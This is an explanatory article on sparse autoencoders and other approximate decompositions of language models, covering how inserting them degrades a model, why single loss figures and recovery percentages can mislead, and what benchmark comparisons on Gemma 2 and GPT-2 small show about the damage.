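# What sparse autoencoders and other approximate decompositions break in a language model, and how to find out by using the degraded model

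## How a decomposition is put into a model, and the proposal to study what it breaks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because the dictionary's entries often correspond to something a person can name, while the raw numbers inside a language model rarely do. When a researcher replaces the activity with the SAE's output, the language model still works, but less well, and the size of the drop in performance is a common measure of how good the SAE is. Researchers have given much less attention to how the model gets worse. It might get worse at recalling facts or keeping track of a long text, or it might get slightly worse at everything.

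SAEs are one kind of approximate decomposition, a method that rewrites a model's activations or weights as simpler parts that reproduce the original imperfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats decomposition as the first of three steps in reverse engineering a network. The researcher breaks the network into parts, hypothesizes what each part does, and tests those hypotheses. Single neurons and attention heads (the units that carry information from one word to another) make poor parts because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Learned dictionaries, such as SAEs, are an attempt to find better ones. If the decomposition misses a part, the omission is hard to repair later, because no hypothesis about the remaining parts will explain what the missing one did.

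### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its basic training is to predict the next token over an enormous amount of text. Inside the model, each token has a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of such a vector at one place in the network for one token.

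The residual stream is a natural place for an SAE because everything the earlier layers have computed about a text reaches the later layers through it. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. The researchers chose a layer five sixths of the way through each model in the GPT-4 series and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, because they expected a layer near the end to hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

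### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

Call the activation x. The SAE first encodes it:

z = ReLU(Vx + c)

Here V is a matrix of learned weights, c is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result z is the sparse code. It has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and nearly all of those numbers are zero. An entry, with its direction and its strength on a given token, is a latent, and the average number of latents active on a token is the SAE's L0. The decoder then turns the code back into a vector of the original size:

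x̂ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one latent, and b is a constant vector. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore the constant plus the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. Whatever remains is the error term:

e = x − x̂

In the simplest version, training adjusts V, c, W and b to make both the squared length of e and the sum of the strengths in z small. These aims conflict because using more latents, or stronger ones, would bring x̂ closer to x but increase the sum. Other versions fix the number of active latents and keep only the strongest. Either way, the SAE reconstructs x less accurately so that the code is short enough for a person to read.

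A toy example shows where the error comes from. The activation is x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.3), and the dictionary has four latents. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the constant b to zero and use an encoder that measures how well x matches each latent's direction, then subtracts 0.5.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | After subtracting 0.5 | Strength in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
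| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0 |

Only the first latent is active. The reconstruction is 1.7 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (1.36, 1.02, 0), and the error term is (0.64, −0.02, 0.30). Half of the squared error arises because latent 1 came out at 1.7 when the true match was 2.2. The other half arises because latents 2 and 3 did not clear the threshold. The squared length of the error is about 10 per cent of that of x, which makes this a decent reconstruction by the usual standard.

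### Insertion at one layer

Insertion, which some researchers call "splicing", means replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction during the forward pass, the computation from text to next-token probabilities. The model processes the text as usual up to the chosen layer. There the researcher passes each token's vector x through the SAE and overwrites it with x̂. If the SAE works on rescaled activations, the researcher must also reverse the rescaling on the output; OpenAI's SAEs, for instance, take vectors with the mean subtracted and the length set to one. The remaining layers run with their original weights on the substituted vectors and produce the probabilities. The degraded model is the original model with the decomposition inserted and the error term left out.

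In the toy case, the later layers receive (1.36, 1.02, 0) instead of (2.0, 1.0, 0.3). Suppose one neuron in the next layer depends only on the second number, and another becomes active only when the third number exceeds 0.2. The first neuron's output hardly changes, because its input is 1.02 instead of 1.00. The second neuron is no longer active, which also disrupts any later computation that depended on it. The same 10 per cent error therefore has little effect on one computation but prevents the other. Researchers cannot tell from the size of the error which computations a real SAE has preserved, and this is the reason to examine the degraded model's behaviour directly.

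With an SAE on the residual stream, later layers receive only its reconstructions, even when they draw on earlier tokens. An SAE fitted to the output of a single component inside a layer is a milder intervention, because the rest of the residual stream passes by it unchanged. When the degraded model writes text, the SAE acts again at every new token, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. An early mistake in an answer can therefore cause later ones, which cannot happen in a test that scores predictions on a fixed text. OpenAI's researchers used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, much shorter than an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

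### Decompositions of computations and of weights

Unlike an SAE, which approximates a vector, a transcoder approximates a computation. It takes the input of one of the model's feed-forward blocks and predicts the block's output through a sparse set of latents. A parameter decomposition approximates the model's weights as a sum of simpler components, only a few of which should matter on any given input. Lucius Bushnaq remarks in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies* that one such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, allows all the components to be run together, and that most of them will not affect the result much. The revealing test is therefore to leave out the components that supposedly do not matter. For a transcoder, the test is to replace the block's true output with the predicted one. The later discussion of decompositions at many layers covers attempts to do this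 at scale.

### Why steering demonstrations hide the damage

By definition, x̂ + e = x, so inserting the reconstruction x̂ and then adding back the error term e restores the original activation exactly, and with it the original model. This is true of any SAE, even one with random weights, so it doesn't test whether the SAE is good.

The point matters because many people know SAEs mainly from demonstrations of steering, in which a researcher raises the strength of one latent and the model starts to bring up the corresponding subject in its answers. Such demonstrations commonly keep the error term. If the researcher raises the strength of a latent with direction d by an amount a, the later layers receive

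x̂ + a·d + e = x + a·d

The reconstruction has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the SAE contributes only the direction d, added to an otherwise unchanged activation. In the toy case, raising latent 1 by 2 gives (3.6, 2.2, 0.3) with the error term and (2.96, 2.22, 0) without it. The third number becomes 0 only in the second case. Fluent output from a steered model is therefore good evidence that d does something recognisable, but no evidence that the dictionary as a whole captures what the model was computing, because the error term supplied the rest.

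### The proposal to examine the degraded model

The suggestion to study the degraded model in its own right appears in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where interpretability researchers often post informal work. The discussion was on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running page of short notes by Bushnaq, who also co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Bushnaq had complained that SAEs reconstruct activations so badly that inserting one usually sets a model's next-token prediction back to what a tenth of its training compute or less would have achieved. The best case he knew of was OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million dictionary entries. Much of the discussion that followed was about how to quantify such a loss.

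One commenter asked whether people had run evaluations on a model with and without an SAE inserted, and thought that even the drops in MMLU performance by category could be informative. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. The model usually answers with the letter of an option, and the researcher counts how often the letter is right. Guessing gives about 25 per cent. The benchmark is convenient here because researchers can give the original and degraded models exactly the same questions, which are already sorted by subject. They can then see with little extra work whether the SAE has reduced accuracy more in, say, chemistry than in history.

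The answer in Bushnaq's thread was that some work of this kind existed, but "nowhere near as much as I think the topic merits", and that systematic studies of where reconstruction errors take effect might be quite informative. The research literature also gives the impression that such work is scarce. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* surveys earlier ways of evaluating SAEs and their errors. It attributes four methods to three of the best-known SAE papers: human inspection of features, automated interpretability, the model's loss with the reconstructions inserted, and plots of how the features are arranged relative to one another. It cites Anders and Bloom (2024) for running this modified model on language benchmarks.

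The advice in the thread was to go beyond benchmarks. Anyone who trains an SAE, or uses another approximate decomposition that degrades performance, should ideally spend some time afterwards "just playing with the degraded model and talking to it" to work out how it has become worse. Nobody in the exchange reported which abilities an SAE destroys or described a protocol for the conversations.

Conversations with the degraded model are still useful alongside the scores, because a multiple-choice benchmark checks only the letter the model picks. It misses a model that picks the right letter and then contradicts itself two paragraphs into an explanation. A commenter on Bushnaq's page generated stories with two very small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's tales. The one-layer model wrote recognisable childish English and held on to names and topics, but it lost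 track of events. In one story, a boy named Caleb is eating an onion in a garden when Caleb turns up with a magical lake. To the commenter, the model seemed not to remember what it had written a paragraph earlier. The two-layer model told a story about a bear and a bird that nearly made sense, and another reader found perhaps one jump in its plot. These were intact models of different depth, with no SAE in either, and a few samples are weak evidence, but reading them was enough to identify a specific fault to test for.

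On the same page, Bushnaq explained that he cared whether a model can still talk because he wanted interpretability to show how GPT-4 can talk at all, well enough that he could sketch a program that talks. The degraded model is a rough check on progress toward that aim. If inserting a decomposition at a single layer leaves the model unable to follow an argument, the latents at that layer lack something that following an argument requires, and a researcher who studies only the latents will not find it. If the model can still follow an argument, that proves less, because all the other layers still run on the original, unexplained weights and may account for most of the ability.

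One participant in the thread agreed that the loss of performance was real, bad and easy to overlook, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful tools, and wanted people to think more about how much they help with practical tasks. That is a reasonable position, and if anything it makes the proposed tests more relevant. A researcher who wants an SAE to study how a model handles medical questions can tolerate a lot of damage to the model's poetry, as long as someone has checked that the damage is there and not in the medical answers.

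## Why one loss figure does not say what broke

Researchers usually sum up the damage from an insertion in a single number, and most of these numbers come from the model's loss, the quantity its training minimised. Two such numbers can give very different impressions of the same degraded model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2 per cent of the loss. It also reports that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. These figures are compatible, but you can't tell from either one whether the model has become worse at chemistry or at grammar.

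### Loss increase and KL divergence

At each position in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. A correct token with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.05 costs 3.0. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

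The loss increase is then the difference that insertion makes on the same text:

ΔL = L(degraded) − L(original)

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) calls this the primary metric for SAEs. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, so the loss increase is the natural log of the ratio of the two perplexities. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Perplexity on the Pile, a large public collection of text, rose from 25 to 40, which is a loss increase of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats. The degraded model typically gave the correct token about five eighths of the probability that the original did.

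More recently reported loss increases are smaller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases between 0.08 and 0.24 nats for nine models, including 0.18 for Pythia-70M. But the test conditions were evidently very different from those in 2023. The intact Pythia-70M had a loss of 4.54 nats in the newer test, a perplexity of about 94, compared with a perplexity of 25 in the test by Cunningham and colleagues. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that SAEs for Pythia-70M have become more than twice as good since 2023.

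The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions with each other instead of with the text. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is the degraded model's, the divergence at one position is

D = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers then average over positions. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the degraded model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the text continues with the first. The loss increase is zero because the correct token has kept its probability. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats because the other two have changed places. On text sampled from the original model's own probabilities, the expected loss increase equals the KL divergence, but on human text the two can differ. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the original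 model's ranking of the wrong tokens is something a researcher wants to explain or just noise.

Unlike KL divergence, the loss increase can be negative, on a single token or even on average. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that inserting an SAE lowered the loss at some layers of diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting it from left to right. A loss increase near zero can therefore hide changes that cancel. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) partly avoids this by averaging the absolute difference in loss, but it takes the difference over a whole sequence, so increases and decreases within a sequence can still cancel.

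### Loss recovered and its baseline

A figure such as 0.2 nats means little to most readers, so many papers put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way is to run the model a third time with the activation set to zero:

loss recovered = ( L(zeroed) − L(degraded) ) / ( L(zeroed) − L(original) )

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means the degraded model matches the original, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than putting zeros in its place, and a negative value means it is worse than zeros.

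Recovery rates can make a poor SAE look good because they use a model with its residual stream set to zero as the baseline, and that model barely works. In the discussion on Bushnaq's page, a newcomer asked how such poor SAEs could have recovery rates in the high nineties, and the reply gave a made-up example. The original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the activation zeroed is 13. The SAE closes 10 of the 11 nats between the zeroed model and the original, so its recovery rate is 10/11, or 91 per cent. But the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from e⁻², about 0.14, to e⁻³, about 0.05, which is a severe degradation for a language model. The zeroed model's loss in this example is even higher than the 10.8 nats that would result from giving every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability.

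The baseline also makes percentages from different parts of a model hard to compare. Suppose that zeroing the output of one attention layer raises the loss only from 2.0 to 2.1, because the rest of the residual stream is untouched. An SAE there that raises the loss to 2.02 recovers 80 per cent, which looks worse than the SAE in the first example, although it raises the loss by only a fiftieth as much.

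One remedy is a less destructive baseline, such as mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many texts, so the later layers receive something closer to their normal input. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes a "performance hit" that uses the mean-ablated model as its reference. If mean ablation gave a loss of 7 nats in the thread's example, the SAE would recover 4 of 5 nats, or 80 per cent. This is lower than 91 per cent, but it is still a percentage of an arbitrary gap.

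Other formulas have similar names. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses 2 − L(degraded)/L(original), which needs no ablated model and gives 0.5 on the thread's numbers. The same SAE insertion has now scored 91, 80 and 50 per cent, so a recovery score can't be interpreted without its formula and the losses used in it.

Variance explained, another common percentage, has the same weakness. It compares the squared length of the error term with how much the activations vary around their mean, and is calculated without running the later layers. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* tested SAEs with eight active latents at a middle layer of two Pythia models. The SAE for the 410-million-parameter model explained 96 per cent of the variance, against 81 per cent for the 70-million-parameter model. The larger model's SAE scored higher even though its squared error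 per token was nearly four times as large, because the activations varied about 18 times as much. Inserting that SAE raised the loss by about 76 per cent. This is an extreme case from lightly trained SAEs, and the confidence interval was wide. With 32 active latents, the increase for the larger model fell from 29 to 8 per cent when the SAE was trained on ten times as much data. The results are therefore good evidence that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still greatly increase the loss, but they are poor evidence of how well a properly trained SAE does.

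### Effective compute

OpenAI's researchers thought it more natural to ask how much training the degradation undoes. Effective compute is

C′ / C, where an ordinary model trained with compute C′ has the loss L(degraded)

and C is the compute that went into the original. The measure rests on the fact that loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so equal steps in loss are not equally expensive. Bushnaq's illustration was that going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is a much greater setback than going from 4.5 to 5.0. A model gets from 5.0 to 4.5 early and cheaply, while getting from 2.0 to 1.5 may take most of the compute it will ever use.

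An SAE can recover 98.2 per cent of the loss in GPT-4 and still leave it performing like a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that zeroing the activations raises the loss by 11 nats, and that at GPT-4's level a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.2 nats. The 1.8 per cent that the SAE fails to recover is then about 0.2 nats, which is equivalent to losing nine tenths of the compute. A rise of 0.4 nats would be equivalent to keeping only 1 per cent of the compute.

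The 10 per cent figure dates from 2024, and few similar measurements have followed. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used it as the example of how much inserting an SAE degrades a model. The most recent measurements come from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), in which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 working subcomponents. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters on each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then ran the model with different subcomponents switched on and looked up when the original model had the same loss during training.

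| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (nats) | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random strength, no lower than its estimated importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rows comparable to GPT-4's 10 per cent are the last two, where the model runs on only the small share of subcomponents that supposedly matter for each token. There the score is 8 to 12 per cent. The 82.4 per cent comes from running every subcomponent, which simplifies nothing for a given token, so it mostly shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The 8 to 12 per cent looks impressive because the decomposition covers the weight matrices in all four layers (though not the ones that turn tokens into vectors and the final vectors into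 predictions), while OpenAI's SAE covered one layer. But the model is much smaller than GPT-4, and Bushnaq had earlier exempted very small, weak models from his scepticism about reconstruction because they have little performance to destroy. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that the comparison assumes the two original models used their training compute about equally efficiently. If one of them trained long past the point of diminishing returns, a small rise in loss would be equivalent to losing a larger share of its compute.

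Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no method other than OpenAI's with a published figure of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* allows a rough estimate, because it scores several Pythia models on the same number of predictions. Inserting the SAE raises Pythia-6.9B's loss from 2.97 to 3.20 nats, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, which is a fifth of its size. Since the Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, the larger model's effective compute with the SAE is a little under 20 per cent. For Pythia-1.4B the degraded loss is 3.30, much better than the intact Pythia-160M's 3.95. That puts the share above 11 per cent, but the paper lists no Pythia model between these two sizes to narrow the estimate. These results are somewhat better than Bushnaq's guess that most SAEs fall between 1 and 10 per cent, but still far below 100 per cent.

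### The dispute over which metric to use

The gap in the Pythia numbers illustrates the main practical objection to effective compute, which is that the right scaling curve is hard to establish for most models. One participant in Bushnaq's thread accepted the reasoning but for this reason normally used the plain loss increase. Establishing the curve requires either smaller models from the same family, scored on identical text, or checkpoints saved during the original training run. Someone who downloads a single open model often has neither. Recent practice reflects this difficulty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the loss change and variance explained, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still reports loss recovered against zeros.

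Another participant suggested KL divergence. Bushnaq answered that on its own it would have the same problem of scale when models become more powerful. Destroying 95 per cent of GPT-2's circuits (the groups of components that carry out particular computations) might change its predictions a lot. In GPT-4, the remaining 5 per cent might still be enough to get most common tokens roughly right, so the same KL divergence would mean far more lost structure. This is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how to count a model's circuits well enough to test it. It is still plausible, because much of ordinary text is easy to predict, and it applies equally to the loss increase.

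The participant who preferred plain loss increases still expected SAEs to be useful, but doubted that anyone yet knew how to evaluate them. Another participant, who supported effective compute, also wanted to measure how well people can explain when individual latents become active. Both conceded that the damage is large but denied that its size settles whether the SAE is any good, and they seem right about that. But no conversion of the average loss into another measure can show which computations survived.

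### Two kinds of damage with the same average

On a text of 10,000 tokens, one degraded model might do slightly worse than the original on every token, while another does just as well as the original on 98 per cent of them and very badly on the rest.

| | Even damage | Concentrated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | 10,000 | 200 |
| Loss increase on each affected token | 0.1 nats | 5 nats |
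| Mean loss increase | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats |
| A correct token with probability 0.9 falls to | 0.81 | 0.006 |

Loss recovered and effective compute depend only on the mean loss, so they are also identical for the two models, even though the models behave differently. The first model is a little less confident, but wherever it previously gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token is still the most likely one. If the 200 tokens in the second case are the answers to sums, the second model can no longer do arithmetic, but it writes about everything else as well as before. The average KL divergence can also be the same for two models that differ in this way.

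The problem is worse for rare abilities, which a researcher could destroy completely without seeing anything unusual in the mean loss. If an ability matters on one token in a thousand, adding 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens raises the mean by 0.005 nats, a sixteenth of the smallest loss increase among the nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

Real SAEs probably fall somewhere between the two columns. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, which suggests that the error is not spread evenly. Errors of the same size can also do different amounts of harm. Effective compute is a little misleading here because it suggests comparing the degraded model with a smaller or less trained one, whose weaknesses are those that training normally produces. GPT-4 with an SAE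 inserted may match that model's loss and still have gaps that no ordinary model with that loss would have.

There is some evidence that loss does not always track results on other tests. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* added a short final training stage that penalised KL divergence as well as squared error. The paper concludes that this is as effective as using that objective throughout, which takes far more compute, yet on supervised downstream tests some scores rose and others fell. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, complain more generally that most earlier work measured progress with proxies of "unclear practical relevance".

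A researcher who already has the loss on every token can also report how the increases are distributed. The share of tokens whose loss rises by more than 1 nat would be zero in the first column and 2 per cent in the second. That difference would show that something specific had broken, though the researcher would still have to find out what the 200 tokens had in common. Benchmarks instead start from a named ability and score the model only on the answers that depend on it, so damage too small to notice in the average loss can appear as a large drop in accuracy.

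## Benchmark scores with and without the decomposition

A researcher can test whether inserting a decomposition has impaired a particular ability by giving the original and degraded models the same questions and comparing how many each answers correctly. The prompt wording, any worked examples and the scoring rule also stay the same. If both models generate text without random sampling, any difference between their scores must come from the insertion.

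A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the layer where the SAE was inserted, its size and L0, and the token positions it covered. The positions can matter a great deal. In a model that answers questions about pictures, *Line of Sight* (2025) found only a slight drop when the SAE replaced the activations at the image tokens, but accuracy near chance when it replaced them at every token. The first token of a text can also be a problem, because its activation is often enormous. The SAEs described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) were trained without extremely large activations, which in two of the Qwen models appeared mostly at the first token. Inserting such an SAE at the first token gives it a kind of input that was excluded from its training.

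The scoring rule affects which kinds of damage show up. Many researchers score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives the letters A to D. A degraded model that can no longer write a sentence still gets a score this way, because one letter is always the most probable. If the model has to write out its answer, a failure to follow the format counts as a wrong answer, even if the model would have given the right letter the highest probability. Under either rule, mild damage spread evenly over all tokens hardly changes accuracy.

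### Three Gemma models on three benchmarks

The most useful published scores are in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025). The paper is mainly about fine-tuning a model around its SAE, but it includes scores for the unmodified model with and without the SAE as a baseline. It tests three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short description of an everyday situation. TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one true option highest, while its BLEU and ROUGE scores compare the wording of the model's own answers with reference answers.

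In each cell, the first figure is the original model's score and the second is the degraded model's, both with one standard error.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.3 ± 0.4 → 44.2 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 0.4 → 64.2 ± 0.4 | 72.1 ± 0.3 → 70.9 ± 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 ± 0.5 → 50.9 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 0.5 → 58.3 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 0.5 → 61.0 ± 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 24.1 ± 1.5 → 23.1 ± 1.5 | 30.5 ± 1.6 → 27.1 ± 1.6 | 33.8 ± 1.7 → 30.2 ± 1.6 |
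| TruthfulQA, BLEU | 30.4 ± 1.6 → 29.9 ± 1.6 | 43.8 ± 1.7 → 40.9 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 → 40.9 ± 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-1 | 26.9 ± 1.6 → 28.2 ± 1.6 | 42.7 ± 1.7 → 39.0 ± 1.7 | 40.9 ± 1.7 → 41.0 ± 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA, ROUGE-2 | 25.6 ± 1.5 → 24.8 ± 1.5 | 38.3 ± 1.7 → 33.4 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 1.7 → 37.1 ± 1.7 |

The paper doesn't state which SAE produced each column. Its default is an SAE on the residual stream at layer 12. Chen and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, in a separate comparison of loss across model sizes. They chose SAEs with about 16,000 latents and an L0 as close as possible to 70. The benchmark scores probably come from similar SAEs, but anyone repeating the test would have to guess which ones.

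The drops on MMLU and HellaSwag are too large to be sampling noise, with the possible exception of the 27B model on MMLU. TruthfulQA is much less informative because it has only 817 questions, which makes its standard errors three or four times as large. Scores fell in nine of the twelve TruthfulQA comparisons and rose in three, and most of the changes are smaller than two standard errors of the difference. The MC1 score fell in all three models, which suggests some real damage, but the TruthfulQA results alone would not establish that these SAEs harm a model.

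Raw drops also understate the damage when the original model is not far above chance. A model that guesses on MMLU gets 25 per cent, so the 2B model had only 24.3 points to lose. The share of above-chance accuracy that the insertion destroyed is

share lost = ( original − degraded ) / ( original − chance )

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21% | 13% | 3% |
| HellaSwag | 14% | 8% | 11% |

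Larger models withstood insertion better on MMLU but not consistently on HellaSwag, where the 27B model lost a larger share of its accuracy than the 9B model did. Each model also has its own SAE, and the three SAEs are not equivalent. If all of them were at layer 12, the SAE was nearly halfway through the 2B model's 26 layers but only about a quarter of the way through the 27B model's 46. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has about seven latents for each dimension of the 2B model's residual stream and fewer than four for each dimension of the 27B model's. The relative depth of the SAE and the relative size of its dictionary therefore change with model size, and three models are too few to separate these influences.

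The loss figures don't support the apparent trend either. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped larger models more, and suggested this may be because those models' SAEs increased loss more to begin with. If so, the model with the biggest loss increase had the smallest drop on MMLU. Perhaps the 27B model's SAE mostly harmed predictions that have little to do with picking the right letter in an exam question. The larger drop on HellaSwag, which is closer to ordinary text prediction, would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

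### What a small drop can hide

The 27B model's drop of 1.2 points on MMLU could come from a few changed answers or from a great many that nearly cancel. A question that only one of the two models answers correctly is a flip. Let a be the share of questions that only the original gets right, and b the share that only the degraded model gets right. The drop in accuracy is a − b. Because both models answer the same N questions, its standard error is

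SE = √( ( a + b − (a − b)² ) / N )

The two cases below are invented, but both give the 27B model's drop on a test of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU.

| | Few flips | Many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original is right (a) | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Only the degraded model is right (b) | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Drop in accuracy | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Questions that flipped | 5.2% | 25.2% |
| Standard error of the drop | 0.19 points | 0.42 points |

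In the first case, the degraded model is close to a copy of the original. In the second, the insertion has changed the outcome on a quarter of the questions, and the two models get similar totals by answering different questions correctly. Chen and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell which case applies. Their standard errors only let us treat the two runs as independent samples, which gives the drop a standard error of 0.5 points. The drop is 2.4 times that, so it is probably real but not certain. A researcher who saves the individual answers can count the questions whose outcome changed without running the models again, and usually gets a more precise estimate of the drop.

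### The stress test of GPT-2 small

Anders and Bloom had already looked at flips in 2024, in an informal stress test of GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model. Bloom had trained an SAE with about 24,000 latents at each of several points along the residual stream, using 128-token stretches of web text. They inserted these SAEs one at a time and ran the model on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a short passage.

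The original model got 26.6 per cent of the words right. Inserting an SAE reduced this appreciably at the late layers but hardly at all at the early ones. Ranking the layers by loss on the same passages gave a slightly different order. For example, loss was about the same with an SAE at layer 10 or layer 11, but accuracy was lower at layer 11.

Anders and Bloom then sorted the passages into four groups by whether both models were right, both were wrong, only the original was right, or only the degraded model was right. All four groups had roughly the same distributions of loss increases and reconstruction errors, so neither quantity did much to predict which answers changed. This can happen because the score depends only on the last word of each passage, while both quantities were averaged over the whole passage. Dozens of slightly worse predictions earlier in the passage need not affect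 the last word.

The groups did differ, as expected, in how the probability of the correct word changed, but this change alone didn't determine whether the model answered correctly. On some passages the degraded model gave the correct word a lower probability than the original had, yet answered correctly where the original had failed, because the words the original preferred had lost even more probability. These flips raise the accuracy score, but it would be odd to say that the SAE improved the model's reading. The effects were also inconsistent across layers. On the same passage, the SAE at one layer might make the prediction much worse, while the SAE at another layer did no harm or even improved it.

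A second benchmark, the Children's Book Test, gives the model 20 sentences from a story, followed by one with a missing word. On 1,000 questions where the missing word was a common noun, the original model scored 41.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to about zero with an SAE at an early layer, and to about two thirds of the original score with one at a later layer. This is the reverse of the pattern on LAMBADA, where SAEs at early layers reduced accuracy less than those at later layers.

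The early SAEs probably did badly on the second benchmark because its passages are long, though someone who had run only that benchmark might have concluded that the SAEs had lost whatever the model needs to follow a story. LAMBADA passages usually fit within the 128 tokens on which Bloom had trained the SAEs, and 20 sentences usually don't. Anders and Bloom checked the effect of length separately by running 1,024-token stretches of web text through the model. The number of active latents, the reconstruction error and the loss were all reasonable up to about position 128. Beyond it, the SAEs were no longer sparse and reconstructed the activations poorly, especially in the early layers. With an SAE near the end of the model, the loss increase stayed fairly low up to about 200 tokens, while the first SAE worked well only up to its training length. Since this happened on the same kind of text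 that the SAEs were trained on, the style of children's books can't be the main explanation.

The reason length matters so much is less clear. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, and an SAE trained on only 128 positions could not have learned the others. Anders thought this explained most of the failure at the start of the model, where an activation is the sum of those two vectors. He doubted that it explained the failure at later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them. Nobody in the discussion reported a test that would settle the question.

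These results come from one small model and one set of early SAEs, so the percentages have little bearing on current models and SAEs. The problem of length still applies to any benchmark. An MMLU prompt with five worked examples can run to several hundred tokens, and if the SAE was trained on shorter texts, the drop in accuracy will combine what the SAE generally fails to capture with the effect of an unfamiliar length. Running the same questions without the worked examples is an easy way to see how much of the drop is due to length.

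### Task accuracy in newer releases

Researchers can download SAEs for much better models than GPT-2 small, so they can run benchmark tests without training their own. *Qwen-Scope* provides 14 groups of SAEs for seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, with an SAE at every layer. But the reports published with these releases don't always include benchmark tests. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which describes another set of SAEs for Qwen models, leaves analyses of particular tasks to future work.

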